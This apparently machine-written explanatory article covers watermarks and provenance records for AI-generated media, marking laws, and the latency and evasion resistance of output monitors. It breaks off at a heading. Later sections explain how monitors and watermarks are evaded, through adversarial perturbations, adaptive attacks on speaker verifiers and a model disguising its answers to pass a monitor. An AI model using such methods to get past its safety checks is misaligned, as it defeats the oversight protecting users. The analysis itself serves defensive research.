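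The PDQ hashes that services use to find known abuse images tolerate small changes, but a cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of the key issued this record for exactly this picture, but not that the record is complete. Some camera makers have adopted C2PA too, so someone could photograph a screen showing an AI-made image and get a validly signed photograph. OpenAI warns that a detected mark doesn't confirm that content is accurate or in its proper context, and doesn't identify who made it.

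The provenance record is metadata, so a screenshot removes it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing and changes of file format as other causes of its loss. Many people who remove a record in these ways don't know they have done it.

### A watermark as a statistical test

A watermark survives a screenshot because it is part of the picture. Google DeepMind's SynthID is the most widely used system whose workings are public. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images, which uses two neural networks. An encoder makes tiny changes to a finished picture, and a decoder looks for them. During training, the researchers randomly alter the marked pictures before passing them to the decoder, so the encoder learns to make marks that are more likely to survive editing. They also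 limit how much the marks can alter the picture's appearance, which keeps the changes invisible.

Google's watermark encoder works on finished pictures, so the company can use it with any generator. By October 2025, Google had watermarked over ten billion images and video frames.

A decoder's output is never perfectly clean, so detecting a watermark is a statistical test. Suppose that the encoder hides a key of 48 bits, each 0 or 1, and that the decoder reads 48 bits from every picture it receives. In an unmarked picture, the bits have nothing to do with the key. If each one matches by chance half the time, independently of the others, the probability of at least k matches is

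P(at least k matches) = [C(48, k) + C(48, k + 1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸

Here C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 48 bits match, and 2⁴⁸ is the number of possible readings, about 281 trillion. An unmarked picture matches 24 bits on average. The table gives the chance that it reaches a higher threshold, and the miss rate for marked pictures after editing has flipped some of their bits.

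| Matches required | Unmarked pictures flagged | Marked pictures missed, 10% of bits flipped | Marked pictures missed, 25% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 48 | 1 in 2,800 | 0.07% | 42% |
| 40 of 48 | 1 in 600,000 | 4.6% | 88% |
| 44 of 48 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 53% | 99.7% |

The right threshold depends on how many pictures someone plans to check. A journalist with one suspicious photograph could use a threshold of 36 matches. A social network that checked a billion unmarked pictures at that threshold would wrongly label about 360,000 of them as watermarked, compared with about 1,700 at 40 matches.

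Searching for many keys makes false matches much more likely. Suppose a company gave each of a million users a different random key to trace pictures to accounts. If it compared an unmarked picture with all million keys and required 40 matches, the picture would match at least one user's key about 81% of the time. Requiring 44 matches would reduce this to 0.08%, but the company would then miss many edited pictures. False matches also become more likely when a voice service compares each upload with a long list of protected voices.

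The calculation also assumes that the bits behave like independent coin tosses, but a real decoder may output certain bits more often for some images, such as a plain blue sky. Gowal and colleagues warn that false positive rates calculated from such assumptions have proved misleading, so they count false positives on real images instead. Measuring very low rates this way requires many images. In a set of 10,000, a rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false positives, and a rate of one in 600,000 would probably produce none.

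### What survives editing

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, and other watermarking systems on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 common changes and set each system's threshold so that it flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked images after the harshest version of each change. The table shows the share of marked images that SynthID-O and three other systems detected under those harsh changes. WAM and VideoSeal are open models from Meta. Where ties at the threshold produced a range, the table gives its midpoint.

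| Change, at its harshest setting | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.4% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Spatial, such as cropping | 99.97% | 76.0% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Several changes combined | 98.1% | 56.0% | 31.2% | 27.5% |
| Average over all 30 | 99.7% | 83.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |

With milder, randomly chosen strengths, SynthID-O's average rose to 99.98%. At these settings, compression was a minor problem for all four systems, but spatial changes were a serious problem for StegaStamp. Cropping or rotating a picture moves the hidden pattern, so a decoder designed to read it from a particular place may not find it.

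These are the maker's own results, and the test probably favours SynthID. The researchers chose the 30 changes by hand, and they point out that developers of rival systems had overlooked some of them, such as small rotations and flips. A system usually performs best on changes it was trained on.

Detecting a mark in a picture is easier than reading the message in it. SynthID-O normally uses a separate score for whether any mark is present, rather than counting matching bits as in the worked example. When the researchers made it rely on matching bits, its detection rate after combined changes fell from 98.1% to about 92%.

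A mark that survives more editing is usually easier to see. Gowal and colleagues had people look for flaws in 1,000 generated images, with and without each watermark. StegaStamp, which survived all the noise and compression in the test, left the most visible flaws, and SynthID-O left the fewest. Logos, pencil sketches and black-and-white pictures are hard to mark because they have little texture to hide the changes.

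A false positive rate of 0.1% would be too high for labelling every picture on a large website if few of them carried the mark. A platform would need a stricter threshold, and its detection rates would then be lower than those in the table.

### Video, audio and re-recording

The test covered only still images, so its percentages don't apply to a compressed video or a song. A video offers more evidence than a picture because a detector can combine the readings from many frames. Ten frames with 48 bits each give 480 bits to compare. If a quarter of them flipped, the other 360 would still match, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. The real gain is smaller because errors tend to cluster in neighbouring frames.

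OpenAI began putting SynthID watermarks in generated audio in July 2026. It warns that its checker may find nothing if a clip is too short or heavily modified, but doesn't publish a detection rate or a false positive rate for audio.

Re-recording is harsher than most digital editing. Someone who films a screen with a phone tilts the picture, blurs it, adds glare and compresses it again. The nearest equivalent in Gowal and colleagues' test is probably the row for combined changes, where SynthID-O did worst and the other systems missed between 44% and 72% of marked images. A song played through a loudspeaker picks up the room's echo and loses some of its highest and lowest frequencies, which could similarly weaken an audio mark.

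### Why text carries a weaker mark

Software can slightly change an image's millions of pixels without anyone noticing, but a sentence has only a few dozen words, and changing one can change the meaning. Text watermarks therefore work through the choice between words that would serve equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a description of the weather, an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). A language model normally makes such choices using a random number. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine that number, so anyone with the key can later check whether the word choices match the numbers it produces.

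Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which is easier to work through. Say the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. The key and the preceding words produce a random-looking number between 0 and 1 for each, perhaps 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey". The software raises each number r to the power 1/p, where p is the word's probability, and picks the word with the higher result:

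overcast: 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31

grey: 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41

Here it picks "grey", but over many sentences it would still pick "overcast" 60% of the time, so a reader couldn't notice any change in the writing.

To test a passage, someone with the key recomputes r for every word and takes the average. In text written without the key, the average is about 0.5. In marked text, it would be about 0.67 if every word were a choice between two equally likely candidates, because the software would always pick the one with the higher r. But when only one word fits, as after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the software picks that word whatever its r is, so predictable words average 0.5 in both marked and unmarked text.

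Predictable words also add noise, because the detector can't distinguish them from free choices. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a free choice at every word, the detector would have a 50% chance of finding the watermark after about 29 words. If only one word in ten were a free choice, it would need about 2,900 words, a hundred times as many.

This is why Anthropic expects a weaker signal in factual passages and code. The mark may also be undetectable when Claude has only corrected someone's grammar, since nearly all the words are the writer's own. Claude's translation of a person's writing does carry the mark, because Claude chooses every word. The detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, so a positive result would be poor evidence that a student had cheated.

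Anthropic gives no detection or false positive rate for its text watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the current models that carry it, along with most of the older ones still in use. In six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly words are chosen. Detection is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to selected companies.

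### The provider's own records

A company can also recognise its own output without putting anything in the file, by keeping a record of everything it generates. It could store a PDQ hash of each picture and compare suspicious files with the collection. At 32 bytes each, hashes of the 4 billion images OpenAI generates each week would take up only 128 gigabytes. A screenshot wouldn't defeat this method, but heavy cropping might. Two users who asked for the same simple logo could also get pictures similar enough to match. Outsiders have to rely on the company to run the search.

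When OpenAI launched Images 2.0 in April 2026, it mentioned "internal tooling" that helps establish whether its products made an image, but it didn't explain how the tools work.

Developers can also train a classifier to recognise generated pictures by their appearance, as detectors of synthetic speech do with sound. OpenAI previewed one for its own images in 2024. Gowal and colleagues describe it as rather fragile under certain changes and consider such detectors generally less reliable than watermarks. A classifier may also identify a picture as AI-made without showing which company's model made it.

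### Who adds the marks and who checks them

OpenAI has attached C2PA records to its images since 2024 and added SynthID watermarks in May 2026. It uses both for Images 2.5, whether people generate the pictures in ChatGPT, in its coding tool Codex or through its service for developers. The C2PA record can include details such as the model and the time, while the watermark carries less information but is more likely to survive. People who want a visible label have to ask for one in the prompt.

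Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's public checker, which OpenAI says supports images, audio and PDFs. The developer version reports C2PA records and SynthID watermarks separately. OpenAI's *Content provenance* includes a sample response for an image with a trusted C2PA record but no SynthID watermark. The opposite result is probably more common for pictures from social media, since posting a picture often removes the record but leaves the watermark. If the checker finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because the picture may have lost its marks or come from another company.

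The checker detects only OpenAI's marks, so someone with a suspicious picture may have to try one company's tool after another. Even that wouldn't cover pictures from open models that people run on their own computers, because users can skip the watermarking step, just as they could switch off Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

People can also remove or forge marks deliberately. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. A forged mark could do as much damage as a missing one, since it would let someone pass off a genuine photograph as fake.

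Most people will never upload a picture to a checker, so the usefulness of these marks depends largely on whether social networks keep and display them. Meta announced in 2024 that it would follow C2PA and show the information on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A network that deletes metadata from uploads removes the provenance record for everyone who sees the picture afterwards. Networks could look for watermarks instead, but each company's watermark needs its own decoder, so a large network would have to run several on every upload.

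### Marking laws in Europe and California

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect for new systems on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The current wording, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, a deadline that has now passed. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

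On the same day, the EU banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Marking such an image as AI-made wouldn't make it legal. A company has to prevent its system from producing the image, through prompt filters, output monitors and the generator's training.

A separate rule in the Act covers visible labels. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), deepfakes must carry a clear label, and so must AI-generated text published on matters of public interest.

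The Commission's code of practice is voluntary and describes one way to comply. Search Engine Journal reports that the code generally requires two separate marks on images, audio and video, because no single technique meets all its requirements. For ordinary text, which has no metadata, the code accepts a watermark alone. OpenAI's images have two marks, but its help page lists only a watermark for audio. The code may permit this, since it requires two marks generally rather than in every case.

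By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code that covers marking. The European Commission's list includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and the voice-cloning company Resemble AI, but not xAI, ElevenLabs or Suno. The law still applies to companies that haven't signed if they offer their systems in the EU, but they have to demonstrate compliance another way.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. It requires large providers to offer a free detection tool, build a hidden mark into their output and let users add a visible one. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) postponed the law's start from January to August 2026. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, from Senator Josh Becker's office, gives the start date as August 1, but National Law Review and other legal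 sources give August 2.

The state changed the law again within two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes SB 1000, which was enacted on 30 September and took effect immediately. The Act had applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the Act now covers small companies whose systems are publicly accessible in California. SB 1000 also rewrote the duties on detection tools and provenance data, so summaries from August are no longer reliable on the details.

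To address the problem of marks that nobody looks at, California will require large online platforms to let users inspect a file's provenance information on the platform itself from 1 January 2027. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices will have to build provenance information into what those devices capture, so more genuine photographs should carry evidence of their origin.

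## How much time does a monitor have?

An output monitor has to decide while the user is waiting, and sometimes while they are already reading or listening, whereas a newspaper can check a picture's watermark months after someone posts it.

A slow monitor can delay the start of the output, delay its completion, or let harmful content reach the user before blocking it. Improving one of these often worsens another. If a chatbot shows nothing until a monitor has checked the full answer, the monitor can block a harmful answer before the user sees any of it, but the user looks at an empty screen while the model writes. If the chatbot streams the answer and the monitor checks it at the end, the user has no extra wait but may read all of a harmful answer before the monitor flags it.

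Images and most videos avoid this conflict. A picture is of little use until it is finished, so the service can hold the file until the monitor has checked it, and the user waits only slightly longer. The service can also hold a song or an audiobook chapter that users download. In a spoken conversation, the user hears each word as the service plays it, so the service can't withdraw it afterward. Text falls in between, because an app can delete a streamed answer from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it. The time limit therefore depends on how a service delivers its output at least as much as on the medium.

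### Checking text sentence by sentence

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, compare three schedules for checking a chatbot's answer. The monitor can wait for the complete answer, pause the generator after each sentence, or check each sentence while the generator writes the next one. Their "sentences" end at any comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so many are only clauses, and "chunk" is a better word. The total time under each schedule is:

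after the answer: T = N/v + D

pausing at each chunk: T = N/v + M × D

in parallel: T = N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

N is the number of tokens in the answer, M the number of chunks, v the generator's speed in tokens per second and D the time one check takes. An average chunk takes (N/M)/v seconds to write. In the parallel schedule, a check that takes less time than that finishes before the next chunk is ready, so Δ is zero and the check adds no delay. No chunk is being written while the last one is checked, so that check always adds D.

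In Yu and colleagues' tests, the average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the generator needs 3.2 seconds for the answer and 0.2 seconds for each chunk:

after the answer: 3.2 + 0.036 = 3.236 seconds

pausing at each chunk: 3.2 + 16 × 0.036 = 3.776 seconds

in parallel: 3.2 + 15 × 0 + 0.036 = 3.236 seconds

Parallel checking seems to save no total time over a single check at the end. If the service shows only text it has checked, though, parallel checking lets the user start reading sooner.

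| Schedule | First text appears | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| After the answer | 3.24 seconds | 3.24 seconds |
| Pausing at each chunk | 0.24 seconds | 3.78 seconds |
| In parallel | 0.24 seconds | 3.24 seconds |

The first chunk takes 0.2 seconds to generate and 0.036 seconds to check. If the monitor checks it while the model generates the rest, the system can release it three seconds earlier than if the monitor waited for the full output.

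A faster generator leaves the monitor less time to check one chunk while the next is being written. Above about 278 tokens per second, an average chunk takes less than 36 milliseconds to write, and the monitor starts to fall behind. At 320 tokens per second, the formula gives a total delay of 107 milliseconds (the paper's 102.5 seems to count one gap too few), which is still small. Real delays would vary more. A chunk such as "However," may have only two tokens, which a generator running at 160 tokens per second writes in 12.5 milliseconds. The estimates also leave out any wait for a busy server, because Yu and colleagues made them by replaying stored answers.

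The service holds back each chunk until the monitor has passed it, so the user sees only the chunks before the one that triggers a block. Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged the harmful answers it caught at chunk 1.72 on average, so the user would have received less than one chunk, or about seven tokens. On WildGuardTest, a set with long answers, stopping early also saved generating 451 tokens per harmful answer, or nine seconds of writing at 50 tokens per second.

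Checking an answer more often gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. SentGuard flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point, which is far too many for an ordinary chatbot, though these test sets contain many tricky cases. Monitors trained on complete answers can do much worse. The version of Qwen3Guard that classifies whole responses had an F1 score of 0.953 on the complete answers in Yu and colleagues' test set, but it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point when it received them piece by piece. Half an answer about explosives can look alarming until the next sentence shows that it is a warning. SentGuard avoids much of this problem because it was also trained on partial answers.

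### Keeping up with every token

A monitor that checks every token has far less time. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, measure whether it can keep up with the ratio

ρ = r/g

where r is the monitor's time per decision and g is the generator's time per token. If ρ is below 1, a decision to block arrives before the next token would appear. Otherwise, the number of extra tokens that get out is roughly ⌈ρ⌉ − 1, where ⌈ρ⌉ is ρ rounded up.

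Their monitors took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. A Llama 3 generator with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 milliseconds per token, and one with 70 billion took 99.2. On average, every monitor kept up with both generators, but the slowest barely kept up with the smaller one (9.5/9.8 = 0.97), so a brief slowdown in that monitor would let an extra token through. SentGuard, at 36 milliseconds, would take 3.7 times as long as the smaller generator takes per token and let out three extra tokens.

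One extra token seldom matters. How much of the answer the monitor needs before it detects the harm matters more, and ρ doesn't measure that. On 813 harmful answers, the largest version of Kavumba and colleagues' monitor triggered by the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases, later in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. A block that counts as on time may still come at the last word of that sentence, after the user has read the rest of it.

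To gain time, the researchers train the monitor to forecast the finished answer's score from a partial answer. They have four language models write four continuations each, score the 16 completed answers with an existing monitor, and use the average score as the training target. For example, "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but its target would be 0.75 if 12 of the 16 completed answers scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Anthropic's 2025 classifier also forecast, but in training, each partial answer got the label of the one answer it came from.

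Forecasting earlier produces more false alarms. When Kavumba and colleagues used the highest of the 16 scores as the target instead of the average, the share of on-time blocks rose from 92.6% to 95.1%, but the false positive rate on harmless answers that resemble harmful ones also rose, from 4.5% to 6.8%.

### Speech that the user has already heard

People notice much shorter delays in conversation than on a screen. In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could respond to speech in as little as 232 milliseconds and in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as people respond to each other. A monitor that held back the first sound for another 300 milliseconds would have nearly doubled the average pause.

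A single response time describes newer voice models that listen while they speak less well. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-Live decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) describes two other current models of this type, PersonaPlex and Raon, which work in steps of 80 milliseconds. A monitor could perhaps finish a calculation in that time, but it needs more than 80 milliseconds of sound to make a judgment, and by then the user may have heard some of it.

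If the model uses a forbidden voice from the start of an answer, the amount the user hears before a block is

exposure = max(0, w + c − b)

where w is the length of audio the monitor needs, c is its computing time and b is how long the service holds back the sound before playing it. Holding back the sound delays every answer by b, including the harmless ones.

The table applies this to a monitor that checks the speaker's voice. Yin and colleagues measured the error rates for an existing speaker verifier on short clips of celebrities. The times are calculated, assuming 0.05 seconds of computing and GPT-4o's average response time of 0.32 seconds.

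| Listening window | Equal error rate | Wrong voice heard, no holding back | Wrong voice heard, 0.3 seconds held back | Response time if the user is to hear none of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 11.25% | 0.55 seconds | 0.25 seconds | 0.87 seconds |
| 1 second | 4.17% | 1.05 seconds | 0.75 seconds | 1.37 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 1.62% | 2.05 seconds | 1.75 seconds | 2.37 seconds |

Doubling the window from one second to two cuts the error rate by more than half, but the user hears another second of the wrong voice or waits another second for every reply. For most voice services, letting the user hear a little of the wrong output is probably better than delaying every reply. At an ordinary speaking pace, a second is two or three words. Hearing that much in one's own voice is unsettling but does little damage. A second of dangerous instructions also does little damage, because they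 take much longer to read out, but a slur does all its harm in one word.

A service can reduce the exposure without a longer pause if its model generates speech faster than the user hears it. At three times normal speed, a one-second window is full after 0.33 seconds. The verdict arrives at 0.38 seconds, when the user has heard 0.38 seconds of the wrong voice instead of 1.05. Models that listen while they speak make conversation feel more natural, but they can't generate speech ahead of time. On each step, PersonaPlex takes in 80 milliseconds of the user's sound and produces 80 milliseconds of its own, so it can't generate the next second of speech until it has received the user's sound from that second.

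Checking the words is easier in a system made of separate parts. *X-Talk* (2025) describes one that transcribes the user's speech, has a language model write a reply and turns the reply into sound, with a response time under a second. If the speech generator can't accept text as it streams, the system cuts the reply into short clauses and plays them one after another. Each clause exists as text before anyone hears it, so a monitor as fast as SentGuard could check it and add at most 36 milliseconds of delay. X-Talk also fills the silence during slow operations with phrases such as "Let me check this for you...", and a service could do the same during a slow safety check. Tone and voice can still be checked only after the sound is generated.

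A monitor that checks both the transcript and the sound can run the two checks at once, so the delay is that of the slower check instead of the sum. Kang and colleagues report that AudioGuard, which combines both checks, has nearly half the latency of Gemini 3 used as a monitor.

### Finished videos

A monitor checking a finished file can take seconds instead of milliseconds. Nahin and colleagues timed SafeLens, their video cascade, on the generated clips from its final test, using one NVIDIA B200 chip. Its probe stage took about 0.04 seconds, its reasoning stage took 5.02 seconds, and the whole system averaged 1.76 seconds.

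The average of 1.76 seconds implies that the probe settled about two thirds of the clips almost at once and that the rest took about five seconds. A company that promised its users a maximum delay would have to plan for five seconds.

Nearly all of that time is spent writing captions (0.55 seconds) and the reasoning and verdict (4.45 seconds). The probe stage avoids this writing, so letting the probe settle more cases saves a lot of time. On the videos that Nahin and colleagues used for tuning, lowering the probe's confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 cut the average time from 1.7 seconds to 0.41, and accuracy stayed between 82% and 83%.

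Even five seconds is probably acceptable for someone who is already waiting for a video to generate.

### Checking a picture before it is finished

Many image and video generators start with random noise and remove it in steps, a process called denoising. A monitor could therefore check a picture before the last step. Partway through, the generator holds a mixture of picture and noise:

x = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

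Here x₀ is the finished picture, ε is the noise, and a rises from almost 0 to 1 as generation proceeds. At each step the generator estimates the noise, and rearranging the formula turns that estimate, ε̂, into a preview of the finished picture:

x̂₀ = (x − √(1 − a) × ε̂) / √a

Any error in the noise estimate is multiplied by √((1 − a)/a) in the preview. When a is 0.01, the factor is about 10, so the preview is little more than a blur. The factor falls to 1 when a is 0.5 and to 0.1 when a is 0.99. A monitor can probably recognise a naked body in a fairly early preview, but not a forged signature or the face of a particular politician. Its error rates on finished pictures wouldn't apply to previews, because previews are blurrier than the pictures it was trained on.

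Stopping violative pictures early saves little computing if few pictures are violative. Suppose that one picture in 1,000 is violative and that a perfect monitor stops each of these after 40% of the steps. It saves 60% of the computing on 0.1% of the pictures, or 0.06% of the total. If the early check on each picture takes more than 0.06% of the computing needed to generate it, the monitor uses more computing than it saves. Stopping early also doesn't reduce users' exposure to violative pictures, unless the service shows them a preview that sharpens as they watch.

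Early checks could still shorten the wait. A service could run a slow reasoning monitor on a nearly finished preview while the generator completes the last steps. The service would then need only a quick second check for details those steps added, such as small text.

### Live video

Live video keeps changing while the monitor works. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general multimodal models on warning of accidents, such as a small child climbing over the rail of a cot. The benchmark doesn't test moderation of generated content, but a monitor for live generated video would have the same timing problem.

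The models received a three-second window of video every 0.3 seconds. To keep up, a model would have to answer within 0.3 seconds. The fastest, GPT-5.4 mini, had a median response time of 3.5 seconds, and two open models run on a single chip took over 100 seconds.

An operator could keep pace with the video by running 12 copies of the fastest model in turn, since 3.5/0.3 is about 11.7. But each verdict would still arrive 3.5 seconds late, and the copies couldn't easily share the running summary that each check in this test passes to the next. The checks would also be expensive. Zhao and colleagues estimate that watching one camera for a day with Claude Opus 4.7 would cost up to $12,000 at one check every three seconds. Checking every 0.3 seconds would cost ten times as much.

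The accuracy results don't include these delays, because the researchers removed the time pressure. Of the first warnings that came after the danger was visible and before the accident, half came 1.7 seconds or less before the accident. With a 3.5-second delay, most of those warnings would have arrived after the accident.

These were large general models queried over the internet, and a small specialised monitor can be much faster. SafeLens's probe stage could run several times in 0.3 seconds, although Nahin and colleagues built it for finished clips.

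Some generators produce live video, such as interactive worlds, where each frame responds to the user's movements, and live avatars, which are generated faces that talk with someone in real time. The user sees the video as it is generated, so there is no finished file to inspect first. At 24 frames per second, a new frame appears every 42 milliseconds. SafeLens's probe stage takes 38 milliseconds, so its ratio of monitor time to frame time would be 0.92. That is just fast enough, but it would keep a very expensive chip busy for each user. SafeLens's reasoning stage would finish about 120 frames too late.

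An avatar that reads the news could run a few seconds behind, as live television sometimes does, but an interactive world can't, because users would wait seconds to see the effect of pressing a button. A service could instead freeze or blur the picture whenever a fast probe flags something, then resume if a slower monitor finds nothing wrong. With one check per second and a false positive rate of 0.1%, a user would get three or four needless freezes an hour, about 18 seconds in all if each lasted as long as SafeLens's reasoning stage. That might be tolerable, but SafeLens's probe wrongly flagged 12.4% of safe generated videos, and at that rate the picture would be frozen more than a third of the time.

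## How hard is each kind of monitor to evade?

A monitor that is fast and accurate on ordinary requests can still fail against someone trying to evade it. How hard it is to evade depends largely on how much of its input that person controls.

| What the monitor checks | What the user controls | What a disguise costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a hosted chatbot | The request, and through it the wording of the answer | Often much of the answer's accuracy |
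| A picture, video or voice from a hosted generator | The request | Depends on what the output is for |
| An uploaded picture or recording | Every pixel or sound sample | Almost nothing |
| Provenance marks in a released file | The whole file | Usually a little quality |
| Output from a generator on the user's own computer | Everything, including whether a monitor runs | Nothing |

### What a disguise costs

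Text is made of separate words, so an evader can't change it by an amount too small to notice. To get past the monitor, the model has to write its answer differently, which tends to make the answer worse. Both disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested made Claude much less accurate on hard science questions.

No comparable measurement seems to exist for pictures or voices, and how much a disguise reduces the output's usefulness to an attacker probably depends on the harm. A diagram that teaches someone to make a toxin has to stay legible and correct, so a disguise should damage it much as it damages text. A fake nude of a classmate can humiliate the victim even if it is crude, as long as the victim is recognisable. A cloned voice used for fraud has to convince a listener, but a worried relative on a bad phone line may accept an imitation too poor for a speaker verifier to match to a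 list of protected voices.

The number of times an evader must succeed also differs, because building a weapon takes many correct answers, while a single abusive picture is harmful on its own.

### Small changes to pixels and sound

An attacker can change every pixel of an image or every sample of a sound recording very slightly, in a pattern calculated to mislead a particular classifier, and people will barely notice. Text is mostly not vulnerable to this kind of attack.

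Qu and colleagues tested image classifiers on images that each had already judged correctly, changing pixel values by at most 1% of their range. Random changes had almost no effect. Under the most damaging calculated changes, each of the five conventional classifiers got fewer than 1% of the images right. The paper's averages are much higher, at 29–51% for these classifiers and 56–73% for two multimodal language models, because they include the random changes. An evader would pick whatever works best, so the worst result matters more than the average. On web images, the worst results for the two multimodal models were 46% and 16%.

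These figures don't apply directly to a hosted service's output monitor, because the user controls only the request. A user can ask for a different style or composition, but that gives far less precise control than setting each pixel.

Users do, however, control the files they upload. Someone who asks for an edit supplies the original pixels, and a voice-cloning customer supplies the recording that the service checks for consent. Calculated changes therefore mainly threaten prompt filters and consent checks, although some could survive an edit and reach the output monitor.

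### Hardening an image classifier

The usual defence is to train the classifier on altered pictures. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, did this with CLIP, the network behind Stable Diffusion's safety checker. For each training picture x, they measured

L = max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖², over all changes δ that alter no colour value by more than ε

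Here φ₀(x) is the original network's embedding of the untouched picture, and φ(x + δ) is the new network's embedding of the altered one. Training searches for the small change δ that moves the embedding furthest from φ₀(x), then adjusts the new network to reduce that distance. The new network learns to give the altered picture nearly the same embedding that the original network gives the untouched one.

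The researchers then built a simple detector that gives each picture the label of the most similar picture in a small labelled collection. They compared it with the detector that the organisation LAION used to clean its public collection of web images. On the usual 0–255 colour scale, ε was 4 steps in training and 8 in the test.

| Detector | Unsafe images caught | Caught after calculated changes | Safe images flagged |
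|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Hardened CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 7.8% |
| LAION's detector with hardened CLIP | 99.8% | 91.0% | 10.4% |

Hardening made evasion much harder and lowered recall on untouched images by only one percentage point, but adding hardened CLIP to LAION's detector raised the false positive rate from 1.8% to 10.4%. That rate would be intolerable for a monitor that blocks images by itself, though it might be acceptable for the first stage of a cascade.

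Monitors are also harder to evade when attackers know less about them. The changes that reduced LAION's detector to 28.2% recall came from an attacker who knew the CLIP network underneath it but not the classifier on top. When the attacker knew both, recall fell to zero. A company that builds its monitor on a public network loses some of the protection of secrecy.

### Hardening a speaker verifier

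Small changes to a recording can also defeat speaker verifiers. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports changes that raised one verifier's equal error rate from 1.25% to 69.35%, although they typically had less than a thousandth of the power of the speech. A rate above 50% is worse than guessing, because altered recordings of impostors tend to score higher than genuine recordings of the right person.

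The defences here clean the recording before it reaches the verifier, a step called purification. An earlier system, described in *MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), hides parts of the sound and uses a generative model and a transcript to rebuild them. It cut the error rate under attack from 73.2% to 18.0%, but raised the rate on ordinary recordings from 1.4% to 4.0%.

The 2026 paper found that rebuilding is mostly unnecessary, because most of the benefit comes from adding noise, which masks the calculated pattern. The researchers therefore trained a network to choose noise that disturbs the pattern more than the voice. The best version reduced the error rate under attack to 4.10%, and its error rate on ordinary recordings was 2.40%. The processing, including verification, takes about 14 milliseconds per second of audio, so it would hardly delay a consent check. The noise makes the recording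 sound worse, but only the verifier has to receive the noisy copy.

### When the evader adapts

Those results came from changes calculated against the verifier alone, as if the evader didn't know about the purifier. Bai and colleagues also recalculated the changes against the purifier and verifier together. The table gives equal error rates.

| Defence | Ordinary recordings | Evader unaware of the defence | Evader adapts to it |
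|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure (noise, then rebuilding) | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, simple version | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| Learned noise, best version | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Plain random noise was the best defence in the table on the fixed test, but the second worst against an evader who adapted. Someone choosing a product by the fixed-test results in the third column would have picked a defence that fails about two times in five once people know how it works.

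The worst case is probably higher than 9.35%, because the adaptive test allowed only 50 rounds of adjustment. With no defence in place, going from 50 rounds to 200 raised the error rate from 69.35% to 81.20%.

In any medium, a fixed test set doesn't show how a monitor performs against attackers who adapt to it, because the set predates the monitor's current version and its items don't change when blocked. For example, *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) describes a check that runs while an image is being generated. The check was right 90.46% of the time on sets containing plainly sexual or otherwise unsafe prompts and 93.77% on sets containing prompts written to evade filters. Disguised prompts should not be easier to catch than plain ones, so the disguises were probably not tailored to this check. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its Images 2.5 card, saying that its findings apply to a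 fixed adversarial test set.

### Fifty tries

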